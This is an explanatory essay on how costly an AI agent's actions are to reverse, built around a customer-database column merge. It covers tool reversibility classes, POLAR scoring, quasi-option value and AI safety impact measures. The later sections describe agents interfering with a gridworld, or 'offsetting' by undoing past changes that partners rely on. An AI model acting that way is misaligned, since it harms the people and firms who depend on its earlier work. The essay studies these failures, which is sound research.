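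Shaik and Venkataraman test recoverability directly. They save the complete state of a simulation, try to get back to the start, and then restore the saved state so that the test doesn't affect the experiment. An agent can do much the same with a copy of the customer database. It could join the names of the 150,000 customers who signed up last month, run the splitting rule on them, and compare the results with the separate names the company still has. This would show how many names need a person's decision and how many the rule gets wrong without flagging them. The test takes almost no effort before the merge. Afterwards, the agent can still run it on the saved copy, but not on customers who joined later.

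The prediction also has to come early enough to act on. In one of Shaik and Venkataraman's tests, the software could predict with high accuracy when a cube would slide off a table, but the robot arm could not reach round to block it. With the table edge close by, the cube fell in about 95% of runs whether or not the software intervened.

### Five classes for tool calls

An agent that works with software acts by calling tools, such as a function that deletes a file or sends a message. Waghmare and Sufi, whose recovery experiments showed rollbacks erasing later work, sort these calls into five classes. (R0 to R4 are names of classes and have nothing to do with the reversal cost R(t).)

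| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested policy for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | Act |
| R1, restorable | Putting back a recorded earlier state | Act, then notify someone |
| R2, compensable | A known further action with a limited, knowable cost | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Ask each time |
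| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall the effect or make up for it | Never act alone |

A call belongs in R1 only if someone has recorded the entire earlier state, the agent or whoever it acts for can already restore it without anyone else's help, and no outside party has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

The merge meets the first two conditions because a saved copy exists and the agent can access the database. It meets the third only until the delivery firm's program next calls the API or the nightly export goes out, perhaps a few hours later. After that it belongs in R2 if the company can put a limit on the cost of going back, and in R3 if it can't. Waghmare and Sufi classify a call by the worst of its effects, so a careful reviewer might choose R3 from the start. Someone who looked only at the database might choose R1.

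Waghmare and Sufi also compiled a registry of draft classes for 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to tools. They put 333 tools in R0, 115 in R4, and only 88 in the three classes in between.

MCP also lets a tool's author label the tool with four yes-or-no hints, according to a post on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog. The hints indicate whether the tool only reads data, whether it may destroy something, whether repeating a call has any further effect, and whether the tool deals with the outside world. Programs must treat the hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

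Waghmare and Sufi converted these hints into classes and could compare the result with their registry for 481 tools. The two differed for 118 tools, nearly a quarter. The hints led to a stricter class for 85 and a more lenient one for 33. For 20 tools, an agent following the hints would not have asked for approval that the registry required. Some disagreement was inevitable because no combination of hints leads to R2. No hint indicates whether a refund or similar remedy exists, or what it costs.

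The registry isn't a reliable benchmark either. Waghmare and Sufi drafted it with AI assistance, and Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150 tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed. Of the 148 tools that received a rating, 75 stayed in their draft class, 67 moved to a higher class and six moved to a lower one.

Most of the matches were at the two ends of the scale. For tools placed in R0 or R4 in the draft, 58 of 68 ratings matched, compared with 17 of 80 for the three middle classes. Only one of the 31 tools classed as restorable in the draft stayed in that class. The middle classes depend on who may have seen a change and who can reverse it, and an agent needs the same facts to estimate how hard the change would be to reverse. A review by one coauthor can't show which ratings are right, but it suggests that two careful people could put the merge in different classes.

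A tool's class can also depend on the setting. When Waghmare and Sufi closed a browser tab and reopened it, unsaved text in a simple text box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari.

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, come closer to a cost. They study what happens when a user changes a request while an agent is still working on it, and define the cost of adapting as

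cost of compensation + work thrown away.

The second term covers only the agent's own discarded steps. If the company in the running example changed its mind after a month, the formula would count the migration the agent had written, but not the program the delivery firm had rewritten.

### POLAR's score

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) combines a search for a way to undo an action with a graded score. For each tool that changes something, a person records in advance which other tool could undo the change, and gives that entry a weight w between 0 and 1 to show how confident they are in it. Before an agent acts, POLAR uses these entries to assemble a sequence of steps that might undo the action, and scores each step.

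| What the entry records | Score of the step |
|---|---|
| An exact inverse | w |
| An inverse that works only under some condition | w if the condition holds now, otherwise 0 |
| Compensation that leaves a loss | w × (1 − loss) |
| The tool uses something up for good | 0 |
| The tool has an effect on outside parties | 0 |

The score of the whole sequence is that of its weakest step:

score(sequence) = minimum of the scores of its steps.

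In the main experiments, POLAR blocked any change for which it found no complete sequence or the score was below 0.80.

Suppose the company writes entries for the merge. Restoring the old columns from the saved copy scores 0.99. Restoring the old API response inconveniences some clients, so it scores 0.9 × (1 − 0.05) = 0.855. The sequence then scores 0.855, and POLAR allows the merge. But if the company also records that the export file goes to outside firms, that step scores 0, and so does the whole sequence.

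Taking the minimum works well for catching a single fatal step, but the score is then a poor guide to how much work a sequence takes. A sequence with one step at 0.855 gets the same score as one with 40 such steps, although the second may take 40 times as much work.

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six language models on simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. The average task reward rose in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and domain. On the airline tasks, four models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. On the shop tasks, five of the six models did worse with POLAR than without it. The tools POLAR often blocked there included the one for returning delivered goods. A return is hard to reverse but may be what the customer wants.

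The models that did best without POLAR tended to lose the most from it, and current models are much stronger than any of the six. Reversibility also may not explain the gains. In a separate test on the airline tasks, Kang and colleagues let POLAR use only exact inverses. The airline entries contained none, so POLAR blocked nearly every change, yet the reward still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version. Preventing the model tested from changing bookings may have been enough to improve its results.

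### Labels that stay the same while the cost grows

All these methods assess an action when the agent takes it or just before. The planning definition concerns the state immediately after the action, POLAR checks its conditions against the current state, and Zhai and colleagues give each action a fixed class. Waghmare and Sufi's records can include an undo window, such as a period in which a customer may cancel an order. Such a window helps when there is a deadline, but the merge has none. The merge might be rated R1 at six in the evening, R2 by the next morning and R3 by the end of the quarter.

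A Model Context Protocol interest group is considering whether the protocol should support hints at run time. Updated hints would help an agent decide whether to undo an old change, but an agent deciding whether to make the change in the first place needs a forecast.

### An estimate in hours

The following estimate is an illustration with assumed figures and not a published method. It adds up three costs of reversing the merge:

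- **The script.** The reverse migration takes 1 hour, whenever someone runs it.
- **The names.** Of each day's 5,000 new customers, the splitting rule leaves 250 for a person to decide. At one minute each, this adds 250 minutes a day. The earlier calculation allowed two minutes, so this one is on the low side.
- **The dependents.** Every two weeks, three more outside programs adapt to full_name. Each would need two working days to change back, which adds 24 hours a week.

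With t in days and the result in hours, the reversal cost is

R(t) = 1 + (250/60)t + (24/7)t ≈ 1 + 7.6t.

Suppose also that the merge contains an error that will make the company want the old columns back. There is a 50% chance that someone finds the error on day 1, because a program fails, a 30% chance that someone finds it on day 30, when the monthly letters go out, and a 20% chance that nobody finds it until day 90, when someone prepares the quarterly accounts.

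| Day | Script | Names | Dependents | R(t), hours | Probability of discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 4.2 | 3.4 | 8.6 | 0.5 |
| 30 | 1.0 | 125.0 | 102.9 | 228.9 | 0.3 |
| 90 | 1.0 | 375.0 | 308.6 | 684.6 | 0.2 |

The expected reversal cost is

0.5 × 8.6 + 0.3 × 228.9 + 0.2 × 684.6 ≈ 210 hours.

An agent that looked only at the undo script would have estimated 1 hour, and one that considered only the most likely case, discovery on the first day, would have estimated about 9 hours. Discovery on day 90 has only a one-in-five chance but accounts for 137 of the 210 hours.

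The 210 hours apply only if there is an error, so before the merge the agent has to multiply them by the chance of one. If 2.5% of such merges contain an error that people would want to reverse, the expected time is about 5 hours, and if 25% do, it is about 52. The agent can't tell from revert records alone which percentage is closer to the true rate.

The delay before discovery has a large effect:

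| Chance of discovery on day 1, 30 and 90 | Mean delay, days | Expected cost, hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 9 |
| 0.8, 0.15, 0.05 | 9.8 | 75 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 15.5 | 119 |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 27.5 | 210 |
| 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 54.2 | 413 |

Because R(t) rises linearly, the expected cost depends only on the mean delay. An agent that used the typical delay instead would underestimate the cost in the original case, where at least half of all errors come to light on day 1 but the mean delay is nearly four weeks.

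To see which input matters most, the agent can halve and double each of them in turn.

| Input | Assumed value | Expected cost if halved | Expected cost if doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script | 1 hour | 209 | 211 |
| Names | 250 minutes a day | 153 | 324 |
| Dependents | 24 hours a week | 163 | 304 |
| Mean delay | 27.5 days | 105 | 419 |

The delay matters most because it multiplies both of the costs that grow. The script's running time hardly matters.

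Halving and doubling treats every input as equally uncertain, but some are much more uncertain than others. If the share of names that need a person were 1% or 20% instead of 5%, the expected work would be 118 or 554 hours, a wider range than halving and doubling the delay gives. The agent can measure this share in advance by testing the splitting rule on existing customers.

The agent can't measure the delay in the same way, because the delay depends on when somebody next needs a family name and notices that it is missing or wrong. But it can check the company's scheduled jobs to see when the names will next be needed. If the last fifth of errors came to light in an annual tax report on day 365 instead of on day 90, the expected effort would triple to about 628 hours.

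The straight line is also a simplification. Suppose the API has 40 outside clients, as in the earlier example, and one or two have adapted after a day, 32 after a month and all 40 by day 90. The cost of changing them back then rises quickly and levels off at 640 hours. With the original chances of discovery, the expected cost is about 410 hours. The delay still matters, but most of the cost of changing clients back builds up in the first month, so finding an error on day 60 instead of day 90 saves little except name repairs.

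Finally, the company doesn't have to reverse the change when it finds an error. If it could repair the error in 300 hours at any time while keeping the change, it would do that on day 90 instead of spending 685 hours on a reversal. The expected work to correct the error would fall from 210 to about 133 hours. For each date, the agent should therefore use the option that takes fewer hours, and it should include only dates on which the company would want to correct the error at all.

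## What is it worth to keep the way back open?

If the name merge turned out to contain an error, reversing it would take about 210 hours on average. Whether the agent should go ahead also depends on what the change is worth and what the company could learn by waiting. Economists developed a way to weigh these factors for roads, wilderness and factories, and the same arithmetic applies to data formats.

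Suppose the company is considering a new layout for its export file. In a month, an industry body will announce whether it is adopting the same layout. If it does (probability 0.6), the new layout will be worth $100,000 to the company. If it doesn't (probability 0.4), the layout will cost the company $80,000 in conversion work. Neither amount accrues before the announcement, and waiting for it costs $10,000. In thousands of dollars, the choices are:

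| Choice today | Body adopts the layout | Body rejects it | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait, then decide | 100 − 10 = 90 | −10 | 50 |
| Commit with no way back | 100 | −80 | 28 |
| Commit, with reversal cost R below 80 | 100 | −R | 60 − 0.4R |

Committing with no way back has a positive expected value, so an agent that asked only whether the layout was worth adopting would adopt it. Waiting is better because the company can still drop the layout after bad news. If the company can go back, committing beats waiting only when

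60 − 0.4R > 50, or R < 25.

The R that matters here is the cost on the day of the announcement. An agent that judged by the undo command might take it to be 5 and expect to gain 58. If R is 60, the company's expected gain is 36, which is 14 less than if it waits. An estimate of 30 would also be much too low, but it would lead the agent to wait, which is the right choice. The agent therefore only needs enough evidence to tell whether R is above or below 25.

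### When the reversal cost is a guess

In *Hard-to-reverse decisions destroy option value*, Schubert and Garfinkel point out that people are often unsure how reversible a decision is, and suggest that this may be a reason to wait for a firmer estimate. They also expect overconfident people to underestimate how many options a decision closes off, and note that people usually know least about strategies they have never tried.

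Suppose the agent thinks there is a 70% chance that R is 5 and a 30% chance that it is 60. The average is 21.5, so committing has an expected value of 51.4 and narrowly beats waiting. Uncertainty about R doesn't by itself count against committing, since only the average matters as long as R stays below 80. But if the agent could find out R first, it would commit when R is 5 and wait when R is 60, for an expected value of

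0.7 × 58 + 0.3 × 50 = 55.6.

Finding out is therefore worth up to 4.2, or $4,200, enough to pay for many phone calls to the firms that load the file.

Schubert and Garfinkel also point out that if a group keeps getting the chance to take a hard-to-reverse step, and the probability of taking it never falls below some minimum above zero, the group will almost certainly take it eventually. The same applies to agents with recurring tasks. An agent that tidies the database every week and has a 2% chance each time of merging the name columns has a 65% chance of merging them at least once within a year.

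### Quasi-option value

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied a similar choice about land. A planner can develop a wilderness now or later but can't restore it afterwards, and will learn more about the consequences over time. This prospect of learning makes preservation more valuable, and Arrow and Fisher called the extra value *quasi-option value*.

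Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, express it as the difference between two valuations of preserving the land today. One assumes that the planner will use the new information when deciding later, and the other assumes that the planner will go by today's averages. If X is what the new layout turns out to be worth, the company's quasi-option value is

E[max(X, 0)] − max(E[X], 0) = 60 − 28 = 32.

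E means the expected value. The first term is the average result of choosing after the announcement, and the second is the result of choosing based on today's average. The cost of waiting cancels because it is the same in both valuations. The difference can't be negative, since the company can always ignore what it learns.

Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached a similar conclusion from a plan for a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. Henry proved that planners who replace unknown quantities with their averages make irreversible decisions too often, even if they don't mind risk.

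Waiting is not always right. The economist Freeman had concluded that quasi-option value could be negative, and Fisher and Hanemann replied that Freeman had confused it with the net advantage of waiting. In the layout example, that advantage is 50 − 28 = 22. If waiting cost 40 instead of 10, the quasi-option value would still be 32, but waiting would yield only 20, so the company should commit at once.

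Fisher and Hanemann also agree with Freeman that nobody can estimate quasi-option value separately and use it as an input to the analysis. It is a result of a properly structured comparison. An agent that has calculated the value of waiting as 50 has already counted the benefit of learning, so adding 32 would count it twice.

Environmental economists were already using the term "option value" for a different concept, which Weisbrod introduced in 1964, according to Reiling and Anderson's *The Relevance of Option Value in Benefit-Cost Analysis*. The usual example is a person who supports a tax to maintain Sequoia National Park but isn't sure of ever visiting it. Fisher (1997) explains in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* that this older value is static, depends on people's dislike of risk and can be negative. Quasi-option value depends on learning over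 time, and it exists even for a company that cares only about average outcomes.

### The bar for an irreversible investment

Robert Pindyck and Avinash Dixit developed the same reasoning for business investment and set it out in a 1994 book. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, gives a simple case. A firm can spend $800 on a factory that makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 this year. Next year the price will move to $150 or $50, with equal probability, and stay there. At 10% interest, the expected income is worth $1,100 today, so building now yields $300. If the firm waits a year and builds only if the price rises, it gets

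0.5 × (1,650 − 800) / 1.1 ≈ $386.

The flexibility to wait is worth $86, so the firm should wait even though the factory looks profitable today. If the factory cost less than $642 to build, the firm should build now, because losing a year of sales would matter more than the risk of a low price.

Pindyck also considers a project whose value keeps changing at random. The firm should then invest only when the value reaches

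V* = I × β / (β − 1),

where I is the cost of the project and β is a number above 1 that gets smaller as uncertainty grows. Pindyck's baseline has an interest rate of 4% and a loss of 4% a year from waiting. If the project's value typically swings by 20% a year, β is 2 and the project has to be worth twice its cost. With swings of 30%, it has to be worth about 2.8 times its cost. If waiting loses 8% a year instead of 4%, the bar for the 20% case drops to about 1.4 times.

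These multiples don't apply to a column merge, because there is no reason to expect its value to follow this kind of random path. But greater uncertainty still raises the benefit needed to justify an irreversible change, and greater losses from delay still lower it.

Economists disagree about whether this is the same quantity as Arrow and Fisher's. Fisher argues that the two are formally equivalent. Traeger (2014) distinguishes quasi-option value, which is the value of learning if one waits, from the investment version, which is the net value of waiting. The layout example supports Traeger, since the first is 32 and the second is 22. The difference is the 10 lost by waiting, so the two would be equal only if waiting lost nothing.

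### Reasons not to wait

Delay has no such benefit if it brings no new information. The OECD lists the opportunity to gather information as a necessary condition for quasi-option value. If the industry body never announced a decision, the company would wait a month, adopt the layout on the same evidence and end up with 18 instead of 28.

Information can also be too unreliable to be worth waiting for. Suppose the company gets a forecast of the decision instead of the decision itself, and the forecast is equally reliable for good and bad news. Waiting then beats an irreversible commitment only if the forecast is right at least 76% of the time. An agent that defers a change "until we know more" should therefore be able to say what it expects to learn and how reliable that information will be.

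Waiting can also cost more than it is worth. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) argues that a firm should invest only when deferring the project costs more than the expected value of the information it would gain. For the layout, the break-even cost of waiting is 32 if there is no way back and 0.4R if there is one. When R is 5, it is only 2, so a company with a cheap way back should rarely wait.

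The case for some development is stronger when a company can learn what it needs to know only by developing. Fisher and Hanemann give the example of oil off the California coast, where a company has to drill exploratory wells to learn whether there is enough oil to sell. They think such cases are less common than they seem, because the main uncertainty is often about what development would destroy, and separate research can address that. For instance, biologists can study the medicinal properties of wild plants without clearing the land.

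The same distinction applies to the name merge. The agent can test the splitting rule in advance, but it may not find out which outside programs sort by family name until one of them receives a file without that column.

Keeping the old arrangement can also close options. In a paper on the precautionary principle, Gollier, Jullien and Treich cite Kolstad's observation that a society can't quickly get back what it has spent on pollution controls if the pollution turns out to be harmless. *Preferences Yielding the "Precautionary Effect"* (De Lara, 2018) lists several later papers on this opposite kind of irreversibility. In software, more things come to depend on the old format while the company waits.

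Suppose that during the month of waiting, other teams write new programs for the old layout, which adds C to the cost of adopting the new one. Waiting then yields 50 − 0.6C. Once C exceeds about 37, even an irreversible commitment is better than waiting. An agent should therefore estimate how entrenched both the old and the new arrangements will become.

### When expecting information makes people less cautious

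The company's choice is all or nothing, but many changes allow intermediate steps, such as moving some partners to a new format now and others later. Expecting better information doesn't necessarily mean a company should take a smaller first step.

In *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) modelled people who consume a possibly toxic product over two periods. The damage depends on their total consumption, and scientists report on the product's toxicity after the first period. A better report lets people adjust in time, which is a reason to consume more now. But they will also expose themselves more heavily if the report is reassuring. This makes their future riskier, so cautious people may cut back now.

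Which effect is stronger depends on the utility function v, which describes how much people value each level of consumption. Gollier and colleagues found that better expected information leads people to cut back early only if

−v‴/v″ > 2 × (−v″/v′).

The left side is *prudence*, the tendency to save more when the future becomes riskier. The bracketed expression on the right is *absolute risk aversion*. For utility functions with constant relative risk aversion γ, the condition reduces to γ < 1. People who expect better science therefore consume less today if γ = 0.5 and more if γ = 2. Similarly, a strongly risk-averse company might move partners to the new format faster because it expects a good test next month.

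De Lara gives a more general condition. Someone who expects more information takes a smaller first step if the information would be worth less after a larger step. This is easy to check for an irreversible merge of columns, because information about the old columns is nearly useless afterward. But De Lara finds that only a restricted class of preferences guarantees the smaller first step for every kind of information.

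Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, reply that the condition of Gollier and colleagues is sufficient but not necessary, so the case for flexibility can hold even when the condition fails. They also argue that the smaller step isn't always the more flexible one. A factory that can easily use workers in place of machines keeps its options open by buying few machines, but one that can't may need many machines to raise its output later.

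Narain and colleagues accept two exceptions, which they consider unusual. One is a constructed example with an oddly shaped benefit function, and the other involves savers who care more about even consumption from year to year than about the total. They maintain that the case for flexibility still holds when a decision-maker adds up benefits over time.

That describes an agent that counts hours or dollars, and the name merge is all or nothing, so Arrow and Fisher's argument applies to the merge fairly directly. The agent needs to apply the argument more carefully when a change is rolled out gradually or when the company has a firm monthly spending limit.

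### Small pilots

A company that can learn only by using a system may still be able to start small. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a firm deciding whether to adopt an AI system while AI is improving. If the firm deploys the system now, it earns something immediately but benefits from only a share of later improvements. If it waits, it can decide after seeing how good AI has become. A pilot costs a little and earns nothing, but the firm learns skills that make a later deployment more valuable.

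The firm's expected gain from each choice, in the model's own units, depends on how much AI improves and how easily the firm can upgrade:

| Expected future capability (today = 1) | Share of improvement captured | Deploy now | Pilot | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.054 | −0.103 | 0.000 |
| 1.8 | 0.2 | −0.098 | 0.117 | 0.014 |
| 1.8 | 0.8 | 0.358 | 0.117 | 0.014 |
| 2.4 | 0.2 | 0.016 | 0.726 | 0.160 |
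| 2.4 | 0.9 | 0.947 | 0.726 | 0.160 |

A pilot is the best choice when the firm expects AI to improve substantially but a system installed today would benefit little from that improvement. If the system is easy to upgrade, the firm should deploy now. A pilot is better than waiting only if the skills it teaches are worth more than it costs. If AI progress becomes more uncertain but its expected level stays the same, piloting and waiting become more valuable but deploying now does not, because a firm that hasn't committed can decline to deploy if progress disappoints.

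The figures are illustrations, not measurements, and Tewari works for a firm that invests in AI. A larger problem for data formats is that a firm in the model can abandon a pilot and lose only what it spent, whereas a real pilot can leave dependents behind. The tab in Makefiles, for example, became entrenched when make had only a dozen users and was in effect still a pilot.

The layout example can include this cost. Suppose now that only use reveals whether the layout is good, and that R is 60. Committing fully yields 36. Waiting teaches nothing, so the company would commit a month later and get 26. A pilot with a tenth of the partners costs 10 and, if it fails, a tenth of the full reversal cost:

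60 − 10 − 0.4 × 6 = 47.6.

The pilot is the best choice as long as it stays small. If the partners passed the new files on until reversing the pilot cost 40, its value would fall to 34, and the company would do better to commit fully. An agent running a pilot should therefore limit who receives its output and set an end date.

### A race between learning and entrenchment

Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, described a more general form of this problem, now known as the *Collingridge dilemma*. People can't predict the social effects of a technology while it is new, and by the time those effects appear, the technology is often too embedded in society and the economy to control easily.

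For the name merge, the dilemma is that R(t), the number of hours needed to reverse it, grows while errors are still being discovered. In the earlier estimate, R(t) rose by about 7.6 hours a day, and repairing an error while keeping the merge took 300 hours. Reversing the merge is therefore the quicker remedy for the first 39 days. The company finds 80% of the errors it would want to correct in that time, and the other 20% on day 90, when someone prepares the quarterly accounts.

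The company can improve its chances by running a trial version of the quarterly accounts in the first month, which would reveal the remaining errors while going back still took less work. Or it could slow the growth in the work needed to reverse the change to about 3.3 hours a day, for example by continuing to collect given and family names separately, so that going back would still be worthwhile on day 90.

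Cost is one obstacle to controlling a risk. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, control also takes technical skill, administrative capacity, legal authority and political support. The company's agent may have the skill to restore the old columns but has no authority over the delivery firm's program.

Collingridge proposed criteria for deciding in ignorance because he did not expect better forecasting to solve the dilemma. Decision-makers should prefer decisions that are easy to correct, choose systems that are easy to control, and keep their future options open. He regarded these as ways of stating the same aim, and accepted that achieving it is usually expensive. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, find that later writers often cite the dilemma but seldom engage with the rest of his argument.

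The criteria are useful when an agent can't put probabilities on the outcomes the way it could with the industry body's decision, but they don't indicate how much to pay for an easier way back. With rough probabilities, the agent can calculate a limit. Suppose the company could cut the cost of reversing the new layout from $60,000 to $5,000 by keeping the old export running alongside it. If the company has to commit today, this raises the expected value from $36,000 to $58,000, so it is worth up to $22,000. If the company can wait for the announcement, waiting already gives an expected value of $50,000, so the easier way back is worth only $8,000.

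## Would the impact measures proposed in AI safety notice entrenchment?

Quasi-option value gives a company a reason to keep a change reversible while it is still learning. AI safety researchers have looked for a more general reason that designers could build into an agent's objective without listing everything the agent must leave alone. An *impact measure* penalizes an agent's action according to how far it moves the world, or what anyone can achieve in it, from a *baseline*, the state or course of events used for comparison. Some of these measures would detect that the name merge is getting harder to reverse, but only if the agent counts steps in proportion to the work they take and can forecast what customers and partner firms will do.

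Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the example of an agent that has to cross a room quickly. Nobody has told it to avoid the vase in its path, so it breaks the vase. They subtract a penalty from the reward for the task:

total reward = task reward − β × d(current state, baseline state).

Here d measures the difference between the two states, and β sets how heavily it is penalized. With a suitable β, the penalty outweighs the few seconds saved by walking through the vase but not the reward for making the omelette. A flat ban on irreversible actions would be simpler, but it would also prevent the agent from ever making an omelette.

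### Measuring a loss of options

Krakovna and colleagues define the *reachability* of state y from state x as

reach(x, y) = the highest expected value of γᴺ that the agent can achieve,

where N is the number of steps from x to y and γ is a discount no greater than 1. With γ = 0.9, a state one step away scores 0.9 and a state forty steps away scores about 0.015. With γ = 1 the measure is *undiscounted*, and the score is simply the probability of ever getting there.

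The most obvious penalty is *unreachability*, which is 1 minus the reachability of the baseline state. It hits its maximum as soon as return becomes impossible, so breaking a hundred vases costs the agent no more than breaking one. *Relative reachability* avoids this by looking at every state x that the agent might want to reach:

penalty = average over all x of max(reach(baseline, x) − reach(current, x), 0).

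*Attainable utility preservation*, which Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli proposed, uses goals instead of states. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, restate its penalty for an action a as

Σ |Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(nothing)| / Σ |Qᵢ(nothing)|,

where Qᵢ(a) is the most reward the agent could still collect after action a if its goal were i. The vertical bars mean that gains in ability count as well as losses, which discourages the agent from amassing power.

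Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, start from the reason side effects matter, which is that people may want the agent to do something else afterwards. They add a *future-task reward* to the reward for the current task:

future-task reward = β × D × Σ F(i) × E[γ^Nᵢ].

F(i) is the probability that the next task is i, and Nᵢ is the number of steps task i would take from the current state. D is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before that.

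Suppose the agent that merged the name columns expects one of two tasks next. With probability 0.3 it will have to write letters that use family names, and with probability 0.7 it will have to print labels with full names. Leaving out β and D, and with γ = 0.9, the reward looks like this:

| | Steps for letters | Steps for labels | Σ F(i) × γ^Nᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No merge | 1 | 2 | 0.84 |
| Merge, first evening | 2 | 1 | 0.87 |
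| Merge, a month later | 40 | 1 | 0.63 |

The merge improves the agent's prospects on the first evening but has made them worse a month later. The result also depends on F. If letters had a probability of only 0.01, the merge would still look better than no merge after a month. Krakovna and colleagues gave every possible goal the same probability, but a company could base F on its scheduled jobs.

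### Choosing a baseline

The literature mostly uses three baselines. The *starting-state* baseline is the state in which the agent began. The *inaction* baseline is the state the world would be in now if the agent had never done anything. The *stepwise inaction* baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing in place of its latest action. For the customer database on day 30, they give very different comparisons:

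| Baseline | What the agent compares the database with |
|---|---|
| Starting state | The database on the first evening, with one million customers |
| Inaction | A database of 1,150,000 customers, all with separate names, and partner firms that still read them |
| Stepwise inaction | The merged database, as it would be without the agent's latest action |

In their 2018 paper, Krakovna and colleagues tested combinations of baselines and measures in *gridworlds*, simulated worlds made of a few squares. In Sushi, a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry person while the agent walks to its goal. The agent should leave the dish alone. In Vase, the belt carries a vase that will break at the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. In Box, a box blocks the way, and the quickest route pushes it into a corner, where it stays stuck. A slightly longer route pushes it to the side. With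 a discount, the agents behaved as follows:

| Baseline | Measure | Sushi | Vase | Box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Unreachability | Leaves the dish | Saves the vase | Corner |
| Starting state | Relative reachability | Takes the dish | Saves the vase | Side |
| Inaction | Unreachability | Leaves the dish | Saves the vase, then puts it back | Corner |
| Inaction | Relative reachability | Leaves the dish | Saves the vase, then puts it back | Side |
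| Stepwise inaction | Unreachability | Leaves the dish | Saves the vase | Corner |
| Stepwise inaction | Relative reachability | Leaves the dish | Saves the vase | Side |

Attainable utility gave much the same results as relative reachability.

Taking the dish is an example of *interference*. Once the person has eaten the sushi, the agent can't reach any state that contains it, and the starting-state baseline penalizes the agent for that loss. Unreachability avoids interference here only by accident. The agent can't return to the starting state whatever it does, so the penalty is always at its maximum and doesn't affect what the agent does.

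Putting the vase back is an example of *offsetting*. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a deviation from the inaction baseline, which the agent removes after collecting its reward. Undiscounted relative reachability avoided this when it counted only losses, because taking a vase off a belt is reversible and so incurs no penalty. But an undiscounted measure doesn't change as a reversal becomes harder, so this remedy doesn't help with entrenchment.

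Krakovna and colleagues describe the experiments as a proof of concept. The experiments favored the measures because, for each penalty, the researchers tried eight values of β and kept the one that scored best on the designer's true preferences. A company couldn't choose β this way for its database because it would have no such score.

The future-task experiments showed a similar pattern. The agent took the sushi in every episode without a baseline, but never with an inaction baseline, which gives no credit for tasks that would have been impossible anyway. Those agents calculated the reward exactly, a method that ran out of memory in a world with three boxes and three coins. In that world, an agent that used a neural network to approximate the reward caused about one side effect per episode, compared with three for an agent without the reward. A database with a million customers has far more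 states, so an agent would have to work with a small sample of goals, which might not include the ones people care about.

### Steps and working hours

Undiscounted reachability gives the merge a perfect score for as long as any way back exists, even one that would take years. A discount fixes this only if the number of steps grows with the work. In the earlier estimate, going back took 8.6 hours on day 1, 229 on day 30 and 685 on day 90. The reachability of the old arrangement then depends heavily on what the agent counts as a step:

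| What counts as a step | Discount per step | Day 1 | Day 30 | Day 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anything | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One command | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| One hour of work | 0.9 | 0.40 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| One hour of work | 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

If the agent counts the undo migration as one step, the score never changes. If it counts hours but keeps the discount of 0.9, the score is close to zero within a week, and after that it is too small to distinguish a bad situation from a worse one. Only the last row tracks the growth of the reversal cost over the whole period. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that their discount covers only the time it takes to reach a state, and suggest adding a term for other costs.

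The steps are also limited to those the agent itself can take. It can't rewrite the delivery firm's program, so a state in which that program reads the old fields again may be unreachable for the agent, even though the firm could make that change in two days.

A more basic difficulty is the choice of the starting state as the target. That state is the database as it was on the first evening, and the agent can restore it from the snapshot with one command on any later day. The reachability of the starting state therefore stays at 0.9, although by day 30 that command would delete the records of 150,000 customers. This problem didn't arise in the gridworlds, because no action there brings back sushi that someone has eaten.

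The inaction baseline sets a better target because it includes the new customers and their separate names. No snapshot contains that state, so the agent can reach it only by having somebody settle the ambiguous names. The stepwise baseline, combined with relative reachability, penalises restoring the snapshot on day 30 without first exporting the new records. That rollback makes every state containing those records unreachable, whereas doing nothing would have kept the records.

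### Undoing old changes and blocking new users

The inaction baseline also causes the offsetting problem. In the baseline world nobody merged the columns, so the agent receives a penalty for each day the merged table exists. Once it has its reward for tidying, it can stop the penalty by splitting the names again. Doing this on the first evening would waste the work but do little harm. By day 30 it would break the 32 outside programs that have switched to full_name, and a penalty that covered only the database would not count them.

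Naiff and Goel warn that an agent that tries to reverse changes from long ago may do severe harm, because people may have made decisions based on those changes. They are less worried about offsetting soon after a change and think it is sometimes useful. They also note that an agent may have made a change before it had any reason to limit its impact. If a company added an inaction baseline to an agent that had already worked there for a year, the agent would then have a reason to start undoing that year's work.

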